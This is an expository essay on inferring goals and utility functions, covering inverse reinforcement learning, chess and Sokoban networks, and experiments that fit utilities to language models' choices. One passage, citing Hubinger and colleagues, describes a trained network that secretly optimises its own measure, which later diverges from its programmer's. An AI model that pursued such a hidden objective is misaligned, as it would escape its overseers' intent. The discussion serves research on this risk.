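Allowing for mistakes creates a more serious problem, because we now have to infer both what an agent wants and how well it pursues that goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote one of the first papers on it and already faced the problem of degenerate rewards. If the reward is always 0, every policy is optimal, so this reward function fits any behaviour.

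*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets worse if we don't know how rational the agent is. The paper represents an agent as a planner p and a reward function R. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so the pair (p, R) fits an agent with policy π if p(R) = π. A planner can be irrational, or can ignore the reward altogether.

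Any reward function then fits any policy, since there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Here are four pairs that fit the maze-solver, if its goal is cell 437:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Find the shortest route to the highest reward | 1 at cell 437, 0 elsewhere |
| Find the shortest route to the lowest reward | −1 at cell 437, 0 elsewhere |
| Run the maze-solver's code and ignore the reward | 0 everywhere |
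| Take the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any move the maze-solver would make, 0 for others |

The last pair uses an indicator function, as in Dewey's construction. We can't rule out any of the pairs by watching the agent in more mazes, because all four lead to the same move in every cell of every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve this problem. We can get the maze-solver's policy by taking the shortest pair that fits it and running that pair's planner on its reward. We need only a few more lines to turn this policy into the third or fourth pair in the table, so neither is much longer than the shortest pair. We can turn the first pair into the second by adding two minus signs.

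For the maze-solver, the pair we had in mind is also about as short as any other. For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a pair contains information about the person judging as well as the person being judged.

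These are reasons to believe the conjecture, but not a proof. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is itself a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that helps people. A machine that chose the second pair would infer that the maze-solver wanted to avoid cell 437 but was very bad at avoiding it.

### Does requiring compression help?

If we require the whole description to be much shorter than a list of moves, all four pairs pass, because each takes about 2,010 bits plus a few lines and covers any number of mazes. Compression therefore shows that the maze-solver's behaviour has a simple source, but not that the source is a goal.

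Counting running time, as Orseau and colleagues suggested, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the third pair takes about as long to run as the original policy. The fourth seems slower, because the planner has to run the maze-solver's code once for every possible move, but we can write a planner that recognises this kind of reward and runs the code only once. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but not pairs that divide the same information more evenly.

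Suppose we decide, before looking at the agent, that the planner must search for routes to the highest reward, perhaps with some random mistakes. This rules out the second and third pairs. We could still adapt the fourth, but its reward would have to contain the maze-solver's code, which takes about 2,000 bits, while the reward in the first pair takes 10. Choosing the simplest pair now gives the answer we expected. Kosoy's definition similarly fixes what it means to do well by a utility function and penalises the function's complexity.

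Armstrong and Mindermann would call the choice of planner a normative assumption, since we can't derive it from the agent's behaviour. "It seeks the highest value of R" and "it seeks the lowest value of −R" imply the same moves, so we can use whichever is more convenient if we only want to predict the maze-solver. But the choice matters a great deal if we want to know what is good for it.

How we explain an agent's behaviour also matters for prediction when the agent makes systematic mistakes. Suppose another maze-solver never enters corridors with red floors, even when they are on the shortest route. It may dislike red floors, or it may want only to reach its goal and have a fault that makes it read red floors as walls. Both explanations take about the same number of bits to describe. If we assume that its planner makes only random mistakes, we have to conclude that it dislikes red floors.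 If the fault is the real cause, we would then be surprised to see the maze-solver walk down a red corridor after the fault was repaired.

Kosoy thought the complexity-based definition might avoid Armstrong's conclusion, and conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. Kosoy later judged that the formal version was false but hoped another version would work. The aim was to observe a policy that is the best possible with limited computing power, then use more computing power to find a better policy for the same goal. That would be very useful, but we would first need to know which of the agent's failures are due to its limited computing power.

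### Which language?

The number of bits also depends on the description language. A language with a built-in command for "keep close to" might make the thermostat's utility function a few bits shorter than its rule, while one with a command for "if below" might make the rule shorter. A difference of a few bits therefore doesn't mean much, which fits Dennett's treatment of the thermostat as a borderline case.

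Fernandez notes that people who use different languages will disagree about the length of a description by at most a constant. This is because we can translate any description by adding a fixed-length program that converts one language into the other. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the constant can be as large as we like. Someone could invent a language that uses a single symbol for their favourite planner and reward, and needs millions of bits for every other pair.

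More evidence can sometimes overcome this problem. Every new maze adds 2,046 bits to the list of the maze-solver's moves and nothing to its goal and planner. With enough mazes, the difference in length will exceed any fixed constant, so people who use different languages will eventually agree that the list is a worse description. But new mazes don't add anything to the other three pairs either, so which of the four is shortest will always depend on the language.

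In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Two programs of the same length produce this call. In one, Alice wants the money, so she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, so she estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The two rewards are exact opposites.

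In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows which cards Bob has. We could also read her program, if we knew that its variables meant what their names suggest.

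## Chess programs that score moves and chess programs that do not

Engineers have built chess programs that play about equally well but choose their moves in different ways, as we can see by reading the programs. Some give every legal move a number and play the move with the highest number. Others output a move directly. If a utility maximiser must compute utilities for its options before it chooses, only the first kind seems to qualify, even if an opponent can't tell the two apart.

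### Three ways to choose a move

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play chess without searching ahead. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make these estimates, while the networks were trained to predict them from the current position.

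They compared three designs:

- **Scoring moves.** The network takes a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program runs the network on every legal move, of which there are usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest estimate.
- **Scoring positions.** The program works out the position after each legal move, and the network estimates the opponent's chance of winning from there. The program plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
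- **Direct output.** The network takes a position and gives a probability to each of the 1,968 moves that chess notation allows. Training rewards it for predicting the move that Stockfish rated best, and the program plays the most probable legal move.

The comparison used small networks with 9 million parameters. The last two columns show each design's lead over direct output in Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength. A player 250 points ahead should score about 80% against the weaker player.

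| Design | Puzzles solved | Lead with the same games | Lead with the same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring moves | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Scoring positions | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Direct output | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When all three designs learned from the same games, the one that scores moves played best, mainly because each position provides about 30 scored moves but only one best move. When they learned from the same number of examples, the two scoring designs were level, and the design that outputs a move directly was still about 250 points behind.

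That doesn't show that a program needs scores to play well. A training example that records only the best move leaves out whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a program that outputs moves directly would largely catch up if it learned from the full range of Stockfish's preferences, though they didn't test this.

They also trained larger move-scoring networks and entered them in a tournament with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela's network outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. Leela normally uses both to guide a search, but it can also play with either alone.

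| Program | How it chooses | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | scores each move | 2025 |
| 136 million parameters | scores each move | 2259 |
| 270 million parameters | scores each move | 2299 |
| Leela, policy only | outputs a move directly | 2292 |
| Leela, value only | scores the position after each move | 2418 |
| Leela with search | looks ahead, using both outputs | 2858 |
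| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | looks ahead | 2935 |

The largest move-scoring network and Leela's policy are only 7 points apart, which is less than the margin of error. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs with different training and inputs, but this one does show that a program can match a strong move-scorer without separately estimating each move's chance of winning. Searching ahead makes a much larger difference, adding 440 points to Leela's value network.

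### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents.

The move-scoring program meets this definition in a minimal way, since it looks through the legal moves for the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues call their programs searchless because the programs don't explore sequences of moves, but looking through a list of 30 options can count as a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

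The definition excludes systems that merely have a useful effect. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't compare ways of doing so; its designer did that. Daniel Filan uses this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which begins with the worry that code might contain an optimiser without its programmer realising. For example, a programmer might train a network to control something and not know that the network chooses its actions by optimising some measure of its own. That measure might match the programmer's at first and later diverge from it.

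Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate what training has optimised a network to do from what the network itself optimises, if anything. Training optimised the direct-output network to predict Stockfish's best move, much as a designer optimised the bottle cap to hold water. This doesn't show that the network optimises anything when it plays. They accept that even a bottle cap has an objective in the behavioural sense, an indicator function, but they consider this neither interesting nor useful.

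They are less sure that search is the right requirement. They are concerned with systems that push the world towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

A lookup table is the extreme case of a chess program that doesn't score moves. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Block argued that the machine wouldn't be intelligent, however well it talked. Someone could make a similar table for chess by running the move-scoring program on every possible position and recording only the move it plays. The table would play exactly the same games as the program, but it wouldn't be an optimiser, because it would contain no scores and compare no moves.

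Nobody could build this table, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. The largest network in the experiment had 2.7 × 10⁸ parameters, and only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so its success on the rest must come from some more general computation. The same is true of Leela's policy. Knowing that a network outputs moves directly is therefore not enough to tell us how it computes them.

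### Reversing the scores

We can test whether a program's choices depend on its scores by changing the scores and seeing what it does. Suppose a player has four legal moves, and three programs attach these numbers to them:

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Estimated chance that Stockfish would choose it | Label added after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 1 |
| B | 75% | 4% | 0 |
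| C | 40% | 0.5% | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0.5% | 0 |

All three programs play A. If we reverse the scores in the first program, so that the highest becomes the lowest, it will play D. It will keep choosing the moves that it estimates are worst for it, and so play to lose. If we reverse the labels in the third program, it will still play A, because it adds the labels after choosing its move.

Ruoss and colleagues made a smaller change to the scores than reversing them. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, and their networks can't detect this because they don't receive the earlier positions. The researchers therefore set a move's score to 50% if it would complete the repetition. From this one change, we can predict that a program will avoid the draw if it has a better move and choose it if all its other moves score below 50%.

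The direct-output program is harder to classify, because it also gives every move a number and plays the move with the highest. If we reverse its numbers, its play will change too. But the reversed numbers would not reliably favour D over C, because the training examples recorded only which move was best, so the program had little opportunity to learn which of the others was worst. In the experiment with small networks, Ruoss and colleagues measured how well each program's ranking of all the legal moves agreed with Stockfish's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The move-scoring network got 0.259 and the direct-output network 0.116. With its numbers reversed, the direct-output program would play badly, but it would probably be worse at picking out the losing moves than a reversed move-scoring program.

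The two sets of numbers also measure different things. If the player is about to lose whatever she does, the estimated chances of winning will all be low, but the probabilities of Stockfish's choice must still add up to 1, and one move may still get 95%. If we add a move E that is exactly as good as A, the chance of winning after A remains 80%, but the probability that Stockfish would choose A falls by about half. The direct-output network's numbers are predictions about a choice, so we can't treat them as utilities simply because the program plays the move with the highest one.

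Passing the score-reversal test is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a wrapper that scores options by first running another agent would also pass.

### Changing what a move does

We can also keep the scores fixed and change the effects of the options, as in the test that separated the thermostat from the maze-solver. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

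The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

EU(right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

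EU(left) = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

The mouse should try to go right. If we move the cheese to the left with probability 0.9, the two figures swap and the mouse should try to go left. They also swap if we leave the cheese where it was but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that changes direction in both cases is choosing its direction to get the cheese, while one that always turns right is not, even though it does equally well under the original conditions.

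The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for example through many trials. This is a problem for systems that have finished learning. Reinforcement learning usually produces a fixed policy, which stays the same when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent, but that the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Likewise, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler.

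Suppose chess had a new rule that a queen disappears from the board whenever it captures a piece. We give the rule to the part of each program that works out legal moves and their results, but we don't retrain any networks.

| Program | What it would do under the new rule |
|---|---|
| Direct output | Go on swapping its queen for pawns, because its network receives only the position |
| Scores moves | The same, because its network receives the position and the move but not the result |
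| Scores positions | Stop making these captures, because it scores a position in which its queen has gone |
| Searches ahead | Stop making them, and also allow for the opponent's queen disappearing when it captures |

The program that scores positions would still overestimate the danger from the opponent's queen, since its network learned under the old rules. Even the program that searches ahead would rely on old estimates at the end of its search.

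The move-scoring program passes one test because its choices depend on its scores, but fails the other because it can't update those scores when we change the effects of a move. Training has built both the effects and the value of moves into its network. Either this program or the direct-output program would count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition if combined with a training process that used the new rules.

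This verdict about the new rule seems right, but the move-scoring program does respond to some consequences. Suppose we keep the ordinary rules and add a black bishop that guards the square where White's queen was about to land. The move now loses the queen, and a good network will give it a lower score, even if the position wasn't in its training data. The scores respond to differences in what a move leads to as long as those differences resemble ones in the training data. Outside that range, we need evidence that they do. Ruoss and colleagues found, for example, that their smallest network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539 in a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

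### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network that outputs a move directly might still compute the consequences of moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network, run without search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A program could choose the sacrifice because it has learned that such sacrifices often work, or because it represents the rook move in advance. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square and updates them through 15 layers, so the researchers could look for the rook move in the numbers for h4.

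The first method was to run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copy the numbers for one square from the second run into the first. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the network was using information stored on that square. Another method was to cut connections between squares, and a third was to train a simple program, called a probe, to read the future move from the network's numbers.

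| Intervention or measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the numbers on the third move's square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 | Log odds of the correct move fall by 1.88 on average, for example from 50% to 13% |
| Do the same for whichever of 61 other squares has the largest effect | Log odds fall by 0.55 on average |
| Set to zero the one connection from the third move's square to the first's, out of about 1.5 million | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, for example from 50% to below 18% |
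| Read the third move's square with a probe | 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network |

The probe shows that the network contains information about the future move, and the interventions show that the network uses it. This is good evidence that the policy looks ahead in these puzzles, though the researchers chose positions in which look-ahead was likely. They also studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares the results of different moves, as an optimiser would.

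Later work gives some evidence that Leela considers several possible moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, but that this depends heavily on the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer version of Leela's network into simpler components and removed them one at a time to see which candidate moves each affected. They found that different moves depended on largely separate, parallel chains of components.

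Lin and colleagues examine a position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the checkmate's lower probability to components that give too much weight to defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. This looks like a flaw in how the network assesses a move, but it doesn't establish that the network calculates a chance of winning for each candidate move and compares those chances.

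### A solution that the network doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's policy would have output if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them. They still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the policy solved.

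Most forgotten solutions involve giving up a piece, and the policy usually replaces them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they altered numbers near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the altered policy solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

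Leela's value output scored the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. So the same network contains a good estimate of the chance of winning and a policy that doesn't maximise it. This also fits the tournament, in which Leela played better by scoring positions than by using its policy.

Leela's policy selects a move from a single run of the network on the current position. The researchers got their two scores by running the network again on the positions that followed. Leela therefore differs from the customer who works out that tea has the higher utility and then, distracted, orders coffee, because the policy had never calculated the scores. It had represented the winning moves, which isn't the same as having a utility for each option.

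The policy doesn't seem to have been pursuing some other goal that its training had rewarded. Training taught it to match how often Leela's search explored each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move on average. If these positions had come up in training, they would have taught the policy to play the solution. We therefore can't identify the policy's goal from its training objective or from the value output, even when those two agree.

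### Plans in Sokoban networks

There is similar evidence outside chess, which may be unusual in how much it rewards look-ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's designers hadn't given it any means of predicting the results of its moves, but the researchers could read from its internal numbers where it would move and push the boxes. It sometimes evaluated variations on its plan, and the way it formed plans suggested a search, though this is weaker evidence than finding the search itself.

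*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how another Sokoban network builds its plans. On a 40-by-40 level, the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares and the network fails. When the researchers adjusted the network's parameters so that the plan could spread further, the network solved the level. The plan therefore affects what the network does. But the plan represents a route rather than a utility, and a network could extend one route without comparing its value with any other route's.

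### Why look inside if the moves are the same?

It may not matter to an opponent which of these programs computes utilities. If she leaves her queen undefended, Leela's policy and the largest move-scoring network will probably both take it. We can predict this well by assuming that each plays as if it wanted to win. A definition that required explicit utilities would exclude Leela's policy, even though it plays strongly without them. A machine could also be dangerous without explicit utilities, since it could be capable without them.

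The behavioural description is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Ruoss and colleagues found that their move-scoring program sometimes failed to finish off a nearly beaten opponent, as a program that maximises its chance of winning would be expected to do. Stockfish's estimates give a 100% chance to every move that leads to a forced checkmate, so a win in three moves and a win in five get the same score. The program also doesn't remember its earlier moves, and may switch between winning plans until it makes a mistake. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them. Anyone who had read the scores could have predicted this problem, just as we can predict from the Sokoban network's fading plan that it will struggle with long routes.

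A mechanistic claim also implies which experiment would refute it. If we reverse the numbers that somebody calls utilities and the program plays as before, those numbers are not its utilities. But finding the right ones can be hard. The move-scoring program has a line of code that compares its scores, while Leela's policy has 109 million parameters and nobody has found a list of utilities in them. That may be because there isn't one, or because the network stores it in a form we don't recognise.

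We can allow for this by requiring utilities to play a causal role, while leaving open where they are and what form they take. For a number to be a utility in the mechanistic sense, it has to depend on what the option would lead to, and the agent's choice has to depend on it. In the move-scoring program, adding the black bishop lowers White's chance of winning after the queen move, which lowers the move's score, so the program chooses a different move. A label added afterwards isn't a utility, because the choice doesn't depend on it. The direct-output program's probabilities affect its choice, but they aren't utilities either, because they measure how likely Stockfish is to pick a move, not how good the result would be.

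This doesn't require the agent to calculate every consequence at the moment of choice. The move-scoring program learned most of them in training, and its scores still change with the position in ordinary chess. But we should specify the range of situations in which the dependence holds. The program maximises its estimated chance of winning when we add a bishop, but it keeps giving up its queen for pawns when we change the rule about captures.

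## Language models asked to choose between outcomes

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Like Leela's policy, it has no line of code that scores outcomes. But we can ask it to choose between outcomes, then look for a utility function that fits its answers, as economists do with shoppers' choices.

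### Purchases by GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, much the same test that the Dutch participants took. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

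The researchers ran each version 100 times and checked every set of 25 choices against GARP, the axiom that rules out cycles of revealed preference. Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets satisfied it. Random choice is unlikely to explain this result, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated GARP.

They then changed how the prompt presented choices. One variation gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets the same. In another, the model picked from a list of 11 bundles. The table shows the average consistency index, which has a maximum of 1, alongside scores for people who took the standard version.

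| Goods | GPT, standard | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 bundles | People, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | 0.980 |
| Money now and later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.985 |
| Money for self and other | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.967 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | 0.963 |

People also became less consistent in the new versions, but their scores fell less. With the reworded prices, GPT hardly responded to which asset was cheaper, although it had responded strongly before. A change in GPT's utility function can't explain its lower scores, because no well-behaved utility function closely fitted the choices it made under the new wording alone.

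*Revealed Rationality* (2026), which also uses GARP to evaluate models, points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. This can happen if a bundle that the shopper passed over cost exactly as much as the one she bought. It is therefore better to also report how many sets of choices satisfy GARP, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested language models on a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The main text describes tests on 18 open-source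 and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but an appendix lists 33.

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the researchers used a random-utility model. It treats the utility of each outcome o as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

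Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% when z is 0, 84% when z is 1 and 98% when z is 2.

Suppose a kayak, a horse and a fall in poverty have means of 0, 1 and 2, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, and the fall in poverty over the horse 84% of the time. We can predict, without asking it, that it will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 98% of the time. If it chose the kayak over the fall in poverty half the time instead, no means and variances would fit all three results.

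Mazeika and colleagues tested their fits by predicting choices they had left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. If a model chose by coin toss, we would expect a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate rankings for four topics and correctly predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average. The lowest accuracy for any model on any topic was 88.9%. Three of the topics involved saving some number of people or animals, where a model could be easy to predict just because it preferred larger numbers. On the fourth topic, political policies,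 the average accuracy was still 92.1%.

### Gambles and open questions

Accurate predictions of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes show that it ranks them fairly consistently. To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes. Some had stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For others, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. One example was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, which could happen with any of several candidates.

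The researchers fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's choices, then compared it with the average utility of the gamble's possible results. In the example above, a gamble with equal chances of the kayak and the fall in poverty should have a utility of 1. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this, because it spaces outcomes by how reliably the model chooses one over another. A model that disliked uncertainty might choose as if the gamble had a utility of only 0.3. For both kinds of gamble, the gap between the fitted and average utilities shrank as models became more capable, so they came closer to maximising expected utility, though some gap remained.

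Another experiment tested whether models value some situations for what they lead to. The researchers described 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings, and checked whether the utilities of the starting points reflected the chances of reaching each ending. The match was closer in larger models, but much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

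The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than picking a painting at random from a long list, but a fairly large share of answers still didn't maximise the fitted function.

### Why the fit isn't empty

Mazeika and colleagues assigned their numbers after seeing the choices, as the observer in the café did. But they had fixed the outcomes in advance, and they gave each outcome the same number in every pair. The model's preference for a horse over a kayak could therefore conflict with its other choices.

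We can measure how much this rules out. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so an arbitrary list of answers to every pair would take 124,750 bits. A ranking of the 500 outcomes takes only about 3,800 bits. If a ranking predicts nearly all of the answers, it is a far shorter description than the list, as the goal and planner were for the maze-solver. (The researchers didn't need to ask about every pair, because they selected the ones likely to be most informative.)

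Language models fail similar tests. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. The judgements had large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This shows that a language model's answers about preferences don't always fit a utility function. It doesn't contradict the results of *Utility Engineering*, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences.

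One objection is that the models only repeat what people have written. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had utilities more similar to one another, and suggested that this was because they had learned from much of the same text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the more general view that language models transmit content from people, as a printing press does. They argue that even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human text, though they also raise a separate challenge to the view.

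A ranking's origin doesn't determine whether the model has it. The man who divides his fruit money as his mother did, for example, still has predictable preferences about fruit. A greater difficulty is that one model can produce several rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A fitted utility function therefore describes a model under a certain kind of prompt, and may not apply when the model is playing another character.

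### Order, wording and forced choice

When two outcomes are close, some models choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" to a question counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as indifference, and show in support that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

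This is plausible, since a person who has to choose between two things she doesn't care about may also tick the first box. But the method is more lenient than the one Choi and colleagues used in the Dutch experiment, where participants lost points if swapping the two accounts made their choices inconsistent. A language model that answered "A" to every question would come out as indifferent between all 500 outcomes, and a function that gave them all the same utility would fit it perfectly. So we should count a good fit as evidence only when the model is also decisive. The larger models were decisive, so this problem doesn't undermine the main result.

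The evidence on wording is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions after long extracts of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions. But *Right vs. Right* (2024) found only 60% to 80% agreement when models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered four versions of the same moral dilemmas. Both results could be correct, because a dilemma is meant to be a close call. A small change in wording can reverse many close calls but barely alter a ranking that runs from asteroid strikes to falls in poverty.

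The sharpest dispute was about how models value human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini objected that the questions didn't make it clear that choosing one outcome meant giving up the other. In one case, the model chose receiving $30 over a person being saved from a terminal illness 68% of the time. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news. When the critic spelled out that the person would die if the model took the money, it chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time. Its preferences between religions and nationalities also became much weaker with the clearer wording.

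One of the paper's authors replied that in their runs the model chose the person over 95% of the time, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom in this experiment. The critic tried again and got each result some of the time, so the $30 example is unreliable. The author also said that the questions about two groups of people did imply a choice between them, because the questions described people "who would otherwise die". But the author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. For instance, when a model could reason before answering, its exchange rates between lives were much closer to one for one.

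These rates are fragile because they depend exponentially on b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A rate of ten to one then corresponds to a difference of 2.3a, and increasing that difference by only 0.7a would double the rate. A change in wording can therefore have a large effect on the rate without changing which country ranks higher, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the rates.

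We also need to know what a model believes before we can infer its utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes this point about decisions under uncertainty, where different utilities can explain the same choice, depending on the probabilities the model assigns. For example, a model may prefer to hear that people in one country have recovered from an illness because of what it assumes about conditions there.

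Forced choices also don't record refusals. A critic pointed out that someone who rejected the whole question would still have to pick a lettered option, and her answer might not show what she would do in real life. The reply was that random-utility models treat such answers as indifference. That works for someone who doesn't mind which outcome occurs, but a doctor who refuses to choose between patients by nationality isn't indifferent, and might give up a great deal to avoid choosing. To represent her preferences, the researchers would have to include refusal as an option.

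### Do the preferences affect what models do?

The most direct evidence on this comes from Zhou and Ackerman, who asked the seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the ranking they had fitted for that model, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece of work was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

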